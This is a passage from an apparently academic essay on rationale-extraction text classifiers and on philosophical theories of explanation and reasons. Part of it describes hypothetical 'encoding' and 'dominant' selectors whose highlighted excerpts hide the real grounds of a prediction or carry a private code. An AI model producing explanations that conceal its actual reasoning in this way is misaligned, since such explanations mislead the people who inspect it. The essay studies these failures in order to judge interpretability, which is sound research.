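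Guessing would produce 45 or more correct answers about one time in six, so the study gives no real evidence that the students understood the selector. But 80 answers are too few to show that they understood nothing. The data are consistent with a true success rate between about 45 and 67 per cent, and people might do better after a hundred examples than after ten.

The replacement experiment also has weaknesses. Some of the new sentences are ungrammatical ("there just be n't much to laugh at"), and a selector could reasonably respond to that. But even if 9 per cent of the counted replacements were faulty, as in the students' sample, and every faulty one changed the rationale, about 27 per cent of the sound replacements would still have changed it for the continuous model and 15 per cent for the other. A more serious problem is that Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected by the continuous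 model whenever its mask value was above zero. Some of the recorded changes may therefore involve words with tiny weights, which would hardly alter what the classifier receives.

The models were also small, with about 7.3 million parameters each, and took roughly 15 minutes each to train on a laptop. The comparison uses one trained model of each kind. This is enough to show that a strict bottleneck doesn't guarantee a stable or predictable selector, but it is weak evidence of how often rationales change in larger models. Two models also can't establish the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Zheng and colleagues tentatively suggest.

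### When several rationales would do

An unstable rationale can still be true. *Breaking Free from MMI* gives the example of a restaurant comment, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", in which either half is enough to show that the writer was pleased. If swapping in a synonym makes the selector switch from one half to the other, the classifier still computes its label from the half it receives, so the bottleneck argument's claim about the dropped words holds. But a reader would be wrong to take the highlight to mean that the model needed those particular words.

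Such redundancy may explain many of Zheng and colleagues' cases, since most changes involved a single word and the students thought the old rationales still adequate. However, the students judged whether the old rationale would support the label for a person, not whether it would produce the label in the classifier. A direct test would apply the old mask to the new sentence. If the label stays the same, both excerpts suffice and the switch made no difference to the answer. If the label changes, the model depended on a word that people consider dispensable, and the excerpt may carry a code. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such codes may explain some of the instability.

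Even in the harmless case, we don't know why the selector kept one half of the comment rather than the other. Both halves are good evidence, so the words alone can't explain the choice. The explanation must lie in what shaped the selector, including its training objective.

### What training rewards

Researchers usually describe the goal of training as maximum mutual information between the rationale and the label. With Y for the label and Z for the rationale, the mutual information is

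I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome we already know has zero. If half of all reviews are favourable, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a good rationale removes most of it.

Because Y is the true label, training rewards the selector for finding evidence of what the reviewer thought, not for reporting what led the model to its prediction. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* that the target is the evidence that best supports the true label rather than the predicted one. The objective therefore targets normative reasons for the label. The claim that the selected words are also the model's reason would need separate support.

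The objective also becomes a poor guide once a rationale is mostly right. Suppose the first half of the restaurant comment raises the probability of the correct label from 50 to 95 per cent, and both halves together raise it to 98 per cent. The first half removes 0.71 bits of uncertainty, and adding the second removes only another 0.15. The classifier's output function makes this worse because it flattens near certainty, which shrinks the gradients. A selector that has found one good phrase therefore gets only a weak training signal to add the other, even though the two are equally good evidence.

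*Breaking Free from MMI* tests this on a trained model for reviews of beer aroma. The experimenters took passages that human annotators had marked as relevant and replaced varying shares of the words with random ones from the same review. Accuracy rose with the share of annotated words, but more slowly once that share passed 60 per cent. A rationale can thus contain much filler without much penalty in training, and a reader who looks for meaning in every highlighted word will sometimes be interpreting filler.

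Not all evidence is redundant in this way. In Puli and colleagues' three-bit example, bit a alone gives 0.12 bits of information about the label, and bit c, which determines whether a matters, gives none on its own. Together they give 0.27 bits, more than the sum. The weakening pull therefore affects texts that make the same point several times, as reviews tend to.

The remedy in *Breaking Free from MMI* is to reward the selector for the length of the vector that the classifier produces from an excerpt before it computes a label. Excerpts with features that the network has learned to use tend to produce long vectors, and the vector keeps growing as genuine words replace random ones. But a long vector shows only that the network reacts strongly to an excerpt, and a classifier that had learned to use full stops might react strongly to those.

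### How joint training narrows the choice

The selector never has direct access to the mutual information. It learns from the classifier's cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the true label. Liu, Deng and colleagues split this penalty into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + misfit

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible use of the excerpt. The misfit (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the correct ones for that excerpt. A classifier fits only the kinds of excerpt it was trained on, so an informative excerpt can score badly because it is unfamiliar.

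In the film review example, suppose that 95 per cent of reviews with "ending moved me" are favourable, compared with 85 per cent of those with "acting is superb". Early in training, the selector happened to select praise for acting. The classifier has therefore received many such excerpts and correctly gives "positive" a probability of 85 per cent for them. It has received few excerpts about endings, so it gives those only 60 per cent. The average penalty is then 0.61 bits for the acting excerpt and 0.77 for the ending excerpt, so the selector keeps selecting the acting excerpt, even though it is weaker evidence. If the classifier had learned both kinds of excerpt equally well, the penalty for the ending excerpt would have been only 0.29 bits.

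Liu and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing in the standard model on reviews of a beer's appearance. After about 100 passes through the training data, the selector changed only about two words per review from one training step to the next, and the rationales stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising on the training data but not on new reviews, which suggests that the classifier was memorising incidental details of the few excerpts it received. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that selectors often collapse to the extreme of keeping every word or none.

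On some hotel-review tasks, the classifier did worse on passages marked by human annotators than on those its own selector supplied. Liu and colleagues consider the human passages more informative and attribute the result to the misfit. Encoding would produce the same result, because a classifier that relies on a private code will do badly on excerpts that don't contain it.

Training the classifier on random excerpts, so that it would learn to assess any excerpt, did not solve the problem. Only about 18 per cent of the words in the appearance data are relevant, and the classifier learned almost nothing from excerpts that were mostly noise. This could also affect methods such as Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X, which relies on random excerpts to keep its classifier from learning a code. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues gave each selected word a 30 per cent chance of being swapped for a random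 unselected one during training, so that the classifier also learns about excerpts similar to the current selection.

If this account is right, the model's history partly explains why it highlights particular words. The selector kept "acting is superb" partly because it encountered praise for acting first, which studying the review alone would not reveal.

### How selection creates a correlation

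The classifier can also come to rely on something that was never evidence, like the full stops described earlier. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues describe this using probabilities. A fragment T is uninformative about the label Y in the full dataset if P(Y | T) = P(Y). However, the classifier learns from excerpts chosen by a particular selector g, so it learns P(Y | T, g), which can be quite different from P(Y).

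Suppose there are 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, all containing a full stop. Early in training, the selector happens to keep only a full stop in 30 of the favourable reviews and 20 of the unfavourable ones. Since 60 per cent of these excerpts come from favourable reviews, the classifier learns to give them a 60 per cent probability of being positive. Joint training then strengthens this correlation. Once the selector keeps only a full stop in 60 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones, the classifier raises that probability to 86 per cent.

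Liu and colleagues' attacking selector, or attacker, could select a full stop from any unfavourable review here, and the classifier would predict "positive". If the classifier relied on words like "superb" instead, the attacker would usually find nothing suitable in an unfavourable review. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever a classifier relies on a useless fragment, some attacker can exploit it, provided the attacker is flexible enough.

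The remedy adds a training term that pushes the classifier's output for the attacker's excerpts towards 50 per cent. If the attacker takes a full stop from each of the 100 unfavourable reviews, and every excerpt has equal weight, the classifier's best output for a full stop falls from 86 per cent to (60 + 50)/170, or about 65 per cent. The selector then gains less from choosing full stops, so it chooses them less often.

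The attacker can also weaken genuine evidence by quoting real praise from a mixed review. This effect is limited if praise is at least as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. At worst, the classifier receives as many excerpts with praise from the attacker, with a target of 50 per cent, as from the selector, with a target of 100 per cent. Its prediction then settles at 75 per cent, which still yields the right label.

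The attacker's success rate fell to about the level of guessing, which is good evidence that the classifier had stopped relying on the fragments the attacker could find. It is weaker evidence about the selector. A dominant selector that decides on hidden grounds and then sends the classifier real praise could still pass the check, because the classifier does respond to praise.

### How far the remedies help

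Wei Liu is the first author of the papers behind all three remedies, which all measure success by overlap with passages that human annotators marked. This overlap is a test of plausibility. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that the annotators marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs, for models that keep about 15 per cent of the words.

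| Dataset | Standard model | Attacker | Vector length | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 48.0 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |

All three remedies help, but the attacker helps much less here than in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. There it raised the standard model's F1 score in all twelve text settings, for example from 48.8 to 57.8 on beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service, with about 10 per cent of words selected. Those figures come from single runs, and the hotel baseline comes from an earlier paper. The difference in selection rate may explain part of the gap, but the five-run averages here are the safer guide to how much the attacker improves rationales.

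The standard model's F1 score on beer aroma also varied widely across five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Its standard deviation was 10.4 points, compared with only 2.4 points for accuracy. Models with the same design and data, and similar accuracy, can therefore differ considerably in what they highlight. A user who receives one of these models cannot tell from the highlight how much of it is due to the seed.

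### Recent changes to the design

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Game-Theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-Centric Self-Explanation Rationalization*, again treat joint training as a cooperative game between the two networks. Dai and Goebel add a teacher, a larger rationale model that has already been trained. The smaller student model's selector learns from the labels and also learns to match the teacher's probability of keeping each word. This gives the student a better start, but it also means that the explanation for some of its choices lies in another network. Dai and Goebel used one teacher for each task, so accidents in that teacher's training could carry over to every student.

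Another option is to stop the classifier from adapting to the selector. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) describes FOCI, a system for microscope slides in which a selector learns which image tiles to keep while the already trained classifier stays fixed. This rules out the feedback loop with the full stops. But the original classifier used the whole slide, so the selected tiles are again a hypothesis about what influenced its output. The selector may also find tiles that happen to trigger the right output, much as Liu and colleagues' attacker finds excerpts that trigger the wrong one.

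*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) uses a simpler selector. The system cuts a long document into overlapping passages, usually of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language network encodes each passage separately. In the main version, a single linear layer then gives every passage a score for each class, and the system keeps the highest-scoring passage for each class. In most of the experiments, that passage's score becomes the document's score for the class, so selection and classification use the same number, and there is no separate selector that could classify the document on its own. Editing a distant part of the document can't change a passage's score, although it can produce another passage that scores higher.

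This partly explains why the system kept a passage. The passage had the highest score, but the score comes from a large language network that is as opaque as before, and a highlight of 256 tokens is much coarser than three words. The simpler design also performs worse on some tasks. It scored 85.3 per cent on sorting newsgroup messages by topic, slightly above an ordinary BERT classifier's 84.8, but 69.2 on labelling European legal acts, where BERT scored 73.1. For predicting authors' birth years from their tweets, the shared scores worked less well in preliminary runs, so Cadigan and colleagues switched to a selector whose scores no longer correspond directly to the answer.

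## What theories of causal explanation require

The bottleneck argument starts from the causal fact that the classifier computes its output only from the rationale, and it draws a conclusion about explanation. Philosophers of science have debated how to justify this kind of inference since the 1940s. We can apply their accounts to three kinds of selector.

An honest selector marks everything in the review that bears on the label, whichever label it supports, and leaves the prediction to the classifier. Zheng and colleagues call such a selector an "unbiased evidence collector". Our encoding selector signals the label by the number of words it keeps, one for "positive" and two for "negative". Our dominant selector bases the label on "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier.

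### What the bottleneck guarantees

Write X for the input, M for the mask, R for the words at the selected positions and Y for the classifier's output. Then

P(Y | R, M, X) = P(Y | R, M)

Once we know the excerpt R and the mask M, learning the rest of the review doesn't change the probability of any output. Philosophers say that R and M screen off the rest of the input from the output. This holds because the classifier receives only the product s(x) ⊙ x, which R and M determine. We have to include M because the classifier also receives the blanks and can respond to their positions.

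The proof does not depend on how the selector chose the mask. The equation holds for all three selectors, and it would hold for one that kept or dropped each word by coin toss. Since every selector satisfies the equation, it gives us no evidence that a particular rationale is good.

Some classic theories of explanation don't separate the selectors either. On Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, as summarised in *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), we explain an event by deducing it from at least one law and a statement of the circumstances. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. For the encoding model, the general premise is that the classifier answers "positive" to every one-word excerpt. This excerpt has one word, so the classifier answers "positive". The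 argument is valid, its premises are true, and its general premise is far simpler than any we could write for an honest model. Hempel's statistical account asks for a regularity that makes the event probable, and the code provides one. A one-word excerpt makes "positive" certain, while the word "superb" in an honest excerpt only makes it likely, because the review may also contain complaints.

### Nearer and earlier causes

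A chain runs from the review through the mask, the excerpt, the classifier's internal vectors and a probability to the label. Later links screen off earlier ones, meaning that once a later link is fixed, the earlier ones make no further difference to the label. If the probability of "positive" is 97 per cent, the label is "positive" whether or not the excerpt contains the words "acting is superb". If screening off were enough for explanation, "because the probability was above 50 per cent" would explain the label better than the words do.

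The excerpt is the last link in the chain that people can read, and a defender can give this as the reason for stopping there. Readability is a sensible reason to display the excerpt, but it is a fact about readers and does not make the excerpt more explanatory than the other links. Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about the model if both the selector and the classifier are black boxes.

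Going further back isn't automatically better. The random seed and the film itself are also causes of the label, and few users want to hear about either. Which link to cite depends on what the person wants to know. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, observe that many disputes about causal chains disappear for a plain classifier, which they treat as having only inputs and an output. A rationale model adds a variable in the middle that depends on the input and influences the output, so the disputes return. (Philosophers of action have a related problem with considerations that cause an action by the wrong route.)

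### Changing the excerpt or changing the review

James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation does not rely on laws in Hempel's sense. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) is an early statement of it. As Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises the account in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, one feature causes another if, in some background circumstances, a "surgical manipulation" of the first would change the second. Explaining an outcome means, at minimum, giving information about its causes.

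In a rationale model, the question "What if the review had said 'dreadful' instead of 'superb'?" can refer to two experiments. We can keep the old mask and give the classifier "acting is dreadful", or we can edit the review and rerun the whole model, which lets the selector switch to "ending moved me". The classifier might well predict "negative" in the first experiment and "positive" in the second. The bottleneck supports conclusions only about interventions under a fixed mask. The table shows what each selector would typically do.

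| Selector | Change a highlighted word in the excerpt | Change a highlighted word in the review | Change another word in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Label can flip | Label can flip, unless other evidence outweighs the change | Label can flip, but the new word then appears in the highlight |
| Encoding | No effect while the word count stays the same | Label flips if the hidden verdict does | Label flips if the hidden verdict does |
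| Dominant | Label can flip | Label may survive if "Iran" stays and the review has another complaint to pass on | Replacing "Iran" flips the label |

By the interventionist standard, the number of words in the encoding model's excerpt is a cause of the output. Replacing "A" with "The" changes nothing, but adding one word changes the output from "positive" to "negative". The dominant selector is harder to fault, because the word "disappointed" is a cause of the classifier's output.

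The last column gives a way to tell the selectors apart. Even in a faithful model, the label might change if an unselected word like "slow" were replaced with "unbearable". But the selector would then have kept "unbearable", so a reader who compared the two highlights would see which word changed the label. When "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", the label changes but neither word appears in either highlight, so the reader can't see the cause by comparing them.

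Woodward also prefers stable causal relationships, which continue to hold when background circumstances change. Yao (2021) applies the idea to AI models in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. The link between the excerpt "disappointed" and the output "negative" is perfectly stable as long as nobody retrains the classifier. The link between the word's presence in a review and the model's output is much less stable, because favourable reviews can also contain "disappointed", and the selector usually recognises those reviews and passes on a different excerpt. A user can learn the stable relationship from the highlight, but she will probably apply it to whole reviews.

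### Why this label and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Yao argues that the alternative determines which causes are relevant, because a relevant cause must make a difference between what happened and that alternative. Suppose the model assigns star ratings and gives our film review four stars. It gives four rather than two because the acting is superb and the ending moved the reviewer, and four rather than five because of the slow start. The model provides the same excerpt for both questions, and an excerpt short enough to satisfy the length penalty may well omit the slow start.

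In the Iran review, the word "disappointed" correctly explains why the classifier labeled the excerpt "negative" rather than "positive". But an explanation of why the model labeled the whole review "negative" rather than "positive" has to mention Iran. Most users want to know about the review, and the highlight explains only the excerpt's label.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure for contrastive explanations that involves hiding words and running the model again. Zheng and colleagues object that a sentence with hidden words is unlike the sentences the model trained on, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Replacing the words leaves no gaps, but someone has to choose the replacements, and the choice can affect the result. For example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" might flip the label when changing it to "Iraq" would not.

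### A classifier small enough to work by hand

These ideas have exact counterparts in logic. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) defines a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of input features that, if left unchanged, guarantee the decision whatever happens to the other features. A necessary reason is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision. Ji and Darwiche (2023) note in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* that other researchers call these abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

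A hypothetical classifier uses three yes-or-no features of a review. W is 1 if the reviewer says she walked out, A is 1 if she praises the acting, and E is 1 if she praises the ending. The classifier answers "positive" if she praises the acting, the ending or both, and does not say she walked out.

| W | A | E | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |
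| 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | negative |

Our film review praises both the acting and the ending, so it has W = 0, A = 1, E = 1. If we fix W = 0 and A = 1 and let E vary, both rows are positive, so the pair guarantees a positive label. W = 0 alone is not enough, because the first row is negative, and A = 1 alone is not enough, because the label is negative whenever W = 1. The pair is therefore a sufficient reason. The same check works for W = 0 and E = 1, so this review has two sufficient reasons. Praise for both the acting and the ending does not guarantee a positive label unless W = 0 is also fixed, as the last row shows.

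To find the necessary reasons, we change features and check whether the label flips. Changing W alone flips it to "negative". Changing A or E alone leaves it at "positive", but changing both flips it. The necessary reasons are therefore {W = 0} and {A = 1, E = 1}. Each shares a feature with every sufficient reason. Otherwise, we could flip the decision without changing any of the features in a sufficient reason, which is impossible because those features fix the decision.

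If the review had praised only the acting, {W = 0, A = 1} would be the only sufficient reason, and changing either feature would flip the label. When the review contains both kinds of praise, "Why positive?" has two correct answers of the same length, as with the restaurant comment in which either half was enough.

Both sufficient reasons include W = 0, meaning that the reviewer did not walk out. A highlight can't show this because there are no words to mark, so "Acting is superb" is never a complete sufficient reason for this classifier, however good the selector is.

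Ordinary text adds another complication, since a word can have thousands of alternatives. In Ji and Darwiche's example, a classifier judges a patient susceptible to a disease, and being at least 55 with blood type A is a sufficient reason for that decision. Type B would have led to the same decision, so "type A or B" is more informative about the classifier than "type A". In the film review, the informative statement would be that the acting is superb, or excellent, or anything else on some list, but a highlight shows only the word that occurred.

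The definition also shows the gap in the bottleneck argument. The excerpt determines what the classifier does once the selector has passed it on. But for the selected words to be a sufficient reason for the whole model's decision, the label would have to stay the same however we rewrote the rest of the review, even if the selector could choose again. The encoding model fails this test because we can keep "A" and turn everything after it into abuse. The dominant selector fails when we keep "disappointed" and change "Iran". The honest selector fails too, because we can always turn the unselected words into a sentence about walking out.

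Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Darwiche gives the example of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 by 16 pixels. In one image of a zero, three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the answer "zero", because any image with those three pixels white gets the same answer, whatever the other 253 show. This is true of the network, and alarming, but few people would accept three white pixels as the reason the image looks like a zero.

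### What the recipient already knows

In practice nobody explains a decision by ruling out every possible input. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition by Joseph Halpern that makes explanation relative to a set K of situations. We can take K to contain the situations that the recipient considers possible. A set of facts explains an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

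- Making the facts true would produce the outcome in every situation in K.
- In every situation in K where the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause of the outcome.
- No smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.
- The facts and the outcome hold together in at least one situation in K.

For someone who knows nothing about the review, praise for the acting doesn't explain the label unless W = 0 is added, because she cannot exclude a walk-out. Someone who knows that the reviewer stayed to the end considers only the first four rows of the table possible. In those rows A = 1 always gives "positive", so praise for the acting is a full explanation for her. Praise for the ending is another full explanation. Chockler and Halpern argue that it is normal for one decision to have several explanations. For example, a cat's ears and nose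 may explain the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

The second condition relies on the notion of an actual cause, which handles cases that simple what-if tests get wrong. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so a simple what-if test wrongly implies that her throw wasn't a cause. Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we test a change. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

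An honest selector with room for one phrase can produce this structure. It passes "acting is superb" to the classifier, but if the review had called the acting dreadful, it would have passed "ending moved me" instead, and the label would still be "positive". Editing the review therefore suggests that the acting made no difference. But if we hold the mask at its actual value and change "superb" to "dreadful", the classifier's label flips, so the praise for the acting was an actual cause.

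This supports the bottleneck argument, but only to a limited extent. "Disappointed" passes the same test in the Iran review, even though "Iran" determined the outcome. Only the encoding selector does badly, because changing the word "A" under a fixed mask has no effect.

As Chockler and Halpern state it, the definition also assumes a recipient who knows how the classifier works but is unsure about the image, since the situations in K have different inputs but the same causal model. A typical user, such as someone looking at a highlighted review, has the whole input but doesn't know how the model works.

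Because certainty is rare, Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which meet the conditions with high probability. These are too easy to find when one outcome is rare. For example, nearly all brain scans from the general population show no tumour, so almost any single pixel explains the answer "no tumour" with high probability. Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring values very close to 1. A rationale model for reviews that are 95 per cent favourable would need a similar correction, because otherwise even a phrase like "and the" would look like a good explanation of "positive".

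### Whether these theories fit neural networks

Erasmus and colleagues hold that four standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else in science. Their example is a network that grades breast density in mammograms and that agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time in clinical use. Using Hempel's deductive account, they would explain one of its classifications by deducing it from every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. They use his statistical account to explain the network's accuracy by its training. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the processes and interactions that led to it, which here are the signals passing through the layers. The newer mechanist accounts describe parts and their activities, which here are nodes and signalling.

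Such an explanation would be enormously long. Erasmus and colleagues reply that a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but they treat understanding as separate from explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand more easily. On this view, the film-review classifier always had an explanation. A highlight could at most be a partial interpretation of that explanation, because deducing the label from the review also requires the selector's weights.

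Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true description that somebody can give. Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts about one network. Knowing that a network is reliable does not tell us how it reached a particular answer. Because the nodes pass only numbers to each other, Páez regards talk of causes inside the network as an analogy and places real causal processes only in the hardware.

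Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This argument is weak because the trained network has one of those settings, and anyone with the file can read it. In his earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez appealed to randomness in how networks train and run, but in his later chapter he accepts that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

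The objection about laws is stronger, but it counts against Hempel's account, not Woodward's. To apply Woodward's interventionist account, we need only change a word or a weight and see whether the output changes. Erasmus and colleagues set this account aside because it includes a pragmatic demand for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying". Páez thinks it fits neural networks more naturally than the four accounts they chose.

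The answer also depends on which theories we include. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) adds the unificationist account, on which good explanations derive many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network has a vast number of weights and covers only breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable in this sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks do contain causal explanations that researchers can extract, so the dispute is still open.

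Páez proposes giving up the search for a definition of explanation and asking instead whether people understand the system. He defines understanding as practical success, such as being able to predict what the system would do in changed circumstances, repair it or game it. The aids that make this possible need not be strictly true. A small decision tree that approximates a network may be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He is less hopeful about isolated what-if examples. In an experiment he cites, by van der Waa and colleagues, such examples did not help people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice or predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the factor but did not help them predict the advice.

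A test based on the pragmatic account can reveal a dominant selector, but only with the right inputs. Someone who has studied many of the selector's highlights will wrongly expect the label to stay the same when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". But she may predict the labels of ordinary reviews very well, and could do so without having seen any highlights, because complaints usually go with negative labels. Zheng and colleagues argue that people need to understand both how the model gets the rationale from the input and how the rationale leads to the label.

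## When a belief or action is based on a reason

Suppose a man wants to lose weight and thinks exercise would help, but he goes to the gym and exercises only to meet a friend. Wanting to lose weight gives him a reason to exercise, but it is not the reason for which he exercises. The missing connection between the reason and the action is called the basing relation. Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* uses this term for actions as well as beliefs.

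### Davidson's causal argument

Until 1963, most philosophers of action denied that reasons cause actions. Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the paper that changed the majority view. In that paper, Davidson analyses a reason for acting as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a want, a sense of duty or a passing urge, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. This pair of attitudes shows what the agent saw in the action, but someone can have both and act for a different reason. Davidson argues that the pair must also cause the action. A man who wants to lose weight and exercises does so for that reason only if his want, together with his belief that exercising is a way to lose weight, causes him to exercise.

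Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver nearing a turn knows he ought to signal and raises his arm. We explain the movement by redescribing it as signalling. But if "signalling" means only that a driver near a turn raised his arm, he could have been waving to a friend. If it means he raised his arm in order to signal, the description already contains the relation we wanted to explain.

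Another objection is that causes require laws, and nobody has a strict law connecting wants with actions. Davidson replies that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thinks some law must cover a want and the action it causes, but that law might be stated in neurological or chemical terms rather than in terms of wants.

An agent's own report can't settle which reason they acted on. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and believes she is doing it to spare him pain, when in fact she is doing it because she wants him out of the way. Something other than her sincere opinion must make one motive the real one. It is less certain that this has to be causation, because Davidson's argument rests partly on the lack of a satisfactory alternative.

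### The climber

Ten years later, Davidson described a counterexample to a simple causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

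Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Requiring a reason to cause the action "in the right way" doesn't solve the problem, because we classify the climber's chain as the wrong way only by already judging that he didn't let go for his reason. A theory of acting for reasons should provide the basis for that judgment.

Some deviant chains go wrong outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and here they don't, because the man planned to kill his victim with a bullet. The climber's chain goes wrong earlier, between his attitudes and the movement of his hand, so we would still need to know how a plan has to produce a movement.

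Adding another attitude doesn't help either. If wanting to be rid of the weight makes the climber want to loosen his hold, this second desire could unnerve him just as the first did. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, but he still held that reasons are causes.

### Two good reasons for one belief

The same gap exists for beliefs. Neta's *Basing is Conjuring* describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs with that appearance are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two adequate reasons to believe the dog is a Chinese Crested, but we can't tell from their adequacy which of them her belief is based on.

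Neta then adds that So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede about dogs, although her evidence shows that she should. She noticed the dog only because Adede pointed, and the words "Chinese Crested" jogged her memory. Her belief is based on what she recalls about the breed. Adede's remark supports the belief and helped to cause it, and So-Hyun is aware of the remark, but it isn't her reason for the belief. A consideration can therefore be both a normative reason and an explanatory reason without being a motivating reason.

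We can often identify the basis of a belief by asking what would undermine it. So-Hyun ought to become less confident if she learned that Chinese Cresteds usually look quite different, but she needn't if she learned that she had misheard Adede. Neta thinks this test gives mostly correct answers but doesn't explain what basing is. Losing the recollection would undermine So-Hyun's belief because she based it on that recollection, so the test presupposes basing.

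### Causes and the superstitious lawyer

Ordinary cases don't decide between the main theories, so philosophers have turned to stranger ones. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, describe an ordinary case in which Sam wakes up feeling sure that it will rain. She has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95 per cent chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and this one had no effect on her. Her belief isn't based on the forecast. A causal theorist can explain this by saying that the forecast didn't cause the belief. A doxastic theorist, who holds that basing depends on what the believer takes to be a good reason, can explain it by saying that Sam doesn't regard the forecast as one.

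Causal theories of belief face a counterexample similar to the climber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* takes it from Alvin Plantinga. You suddenly see Sylvia and believe that you see her. The belief rattles you, so you drop your tea, scald your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. The first belief helped to cause the second but is not part of your reason for it.

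Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. A direct cause is, roughly, one that would still make a difference to the belief if we held fixed everything else that affects it. Your belief about Sylvia affects your belief about your leg only through the tea and the pain, so it doesn't count. But this also excludes the early steps of good reasoning. Suppose Sally believes p, infers q from it, and then infers t from q. On McCain's theory, her belief in t is not based on p. He replies that it still depends on p, but many people would say that p was one of her reasons.

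Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a superstitious lawyer challenges the assumption that a reason must cause a belief to be its basis. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer's tarot cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and the lawyer has absolute faith in them. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but conclusive argument that the cards are right. He sees that the argument works, but he wants so badly for the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone could not have persuaded him. Only his faith in the cards keeps him believing that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

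Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, his belief is based on something that plays no part in causing it. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows or is justified if his belief comes from the cards alone. Bondy and Carter argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises is enough to base the belief on them, but they don't argue that he has knowledge.

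The example is weak evidence for either side, since people's judgements about it differ and its details are hard to keep in mind at once. But it shows that a causal theorist has to say someone can understand a proof, accept it and cite it in court without the proof being why they believe the conclusion.

### What would have happened otherwise

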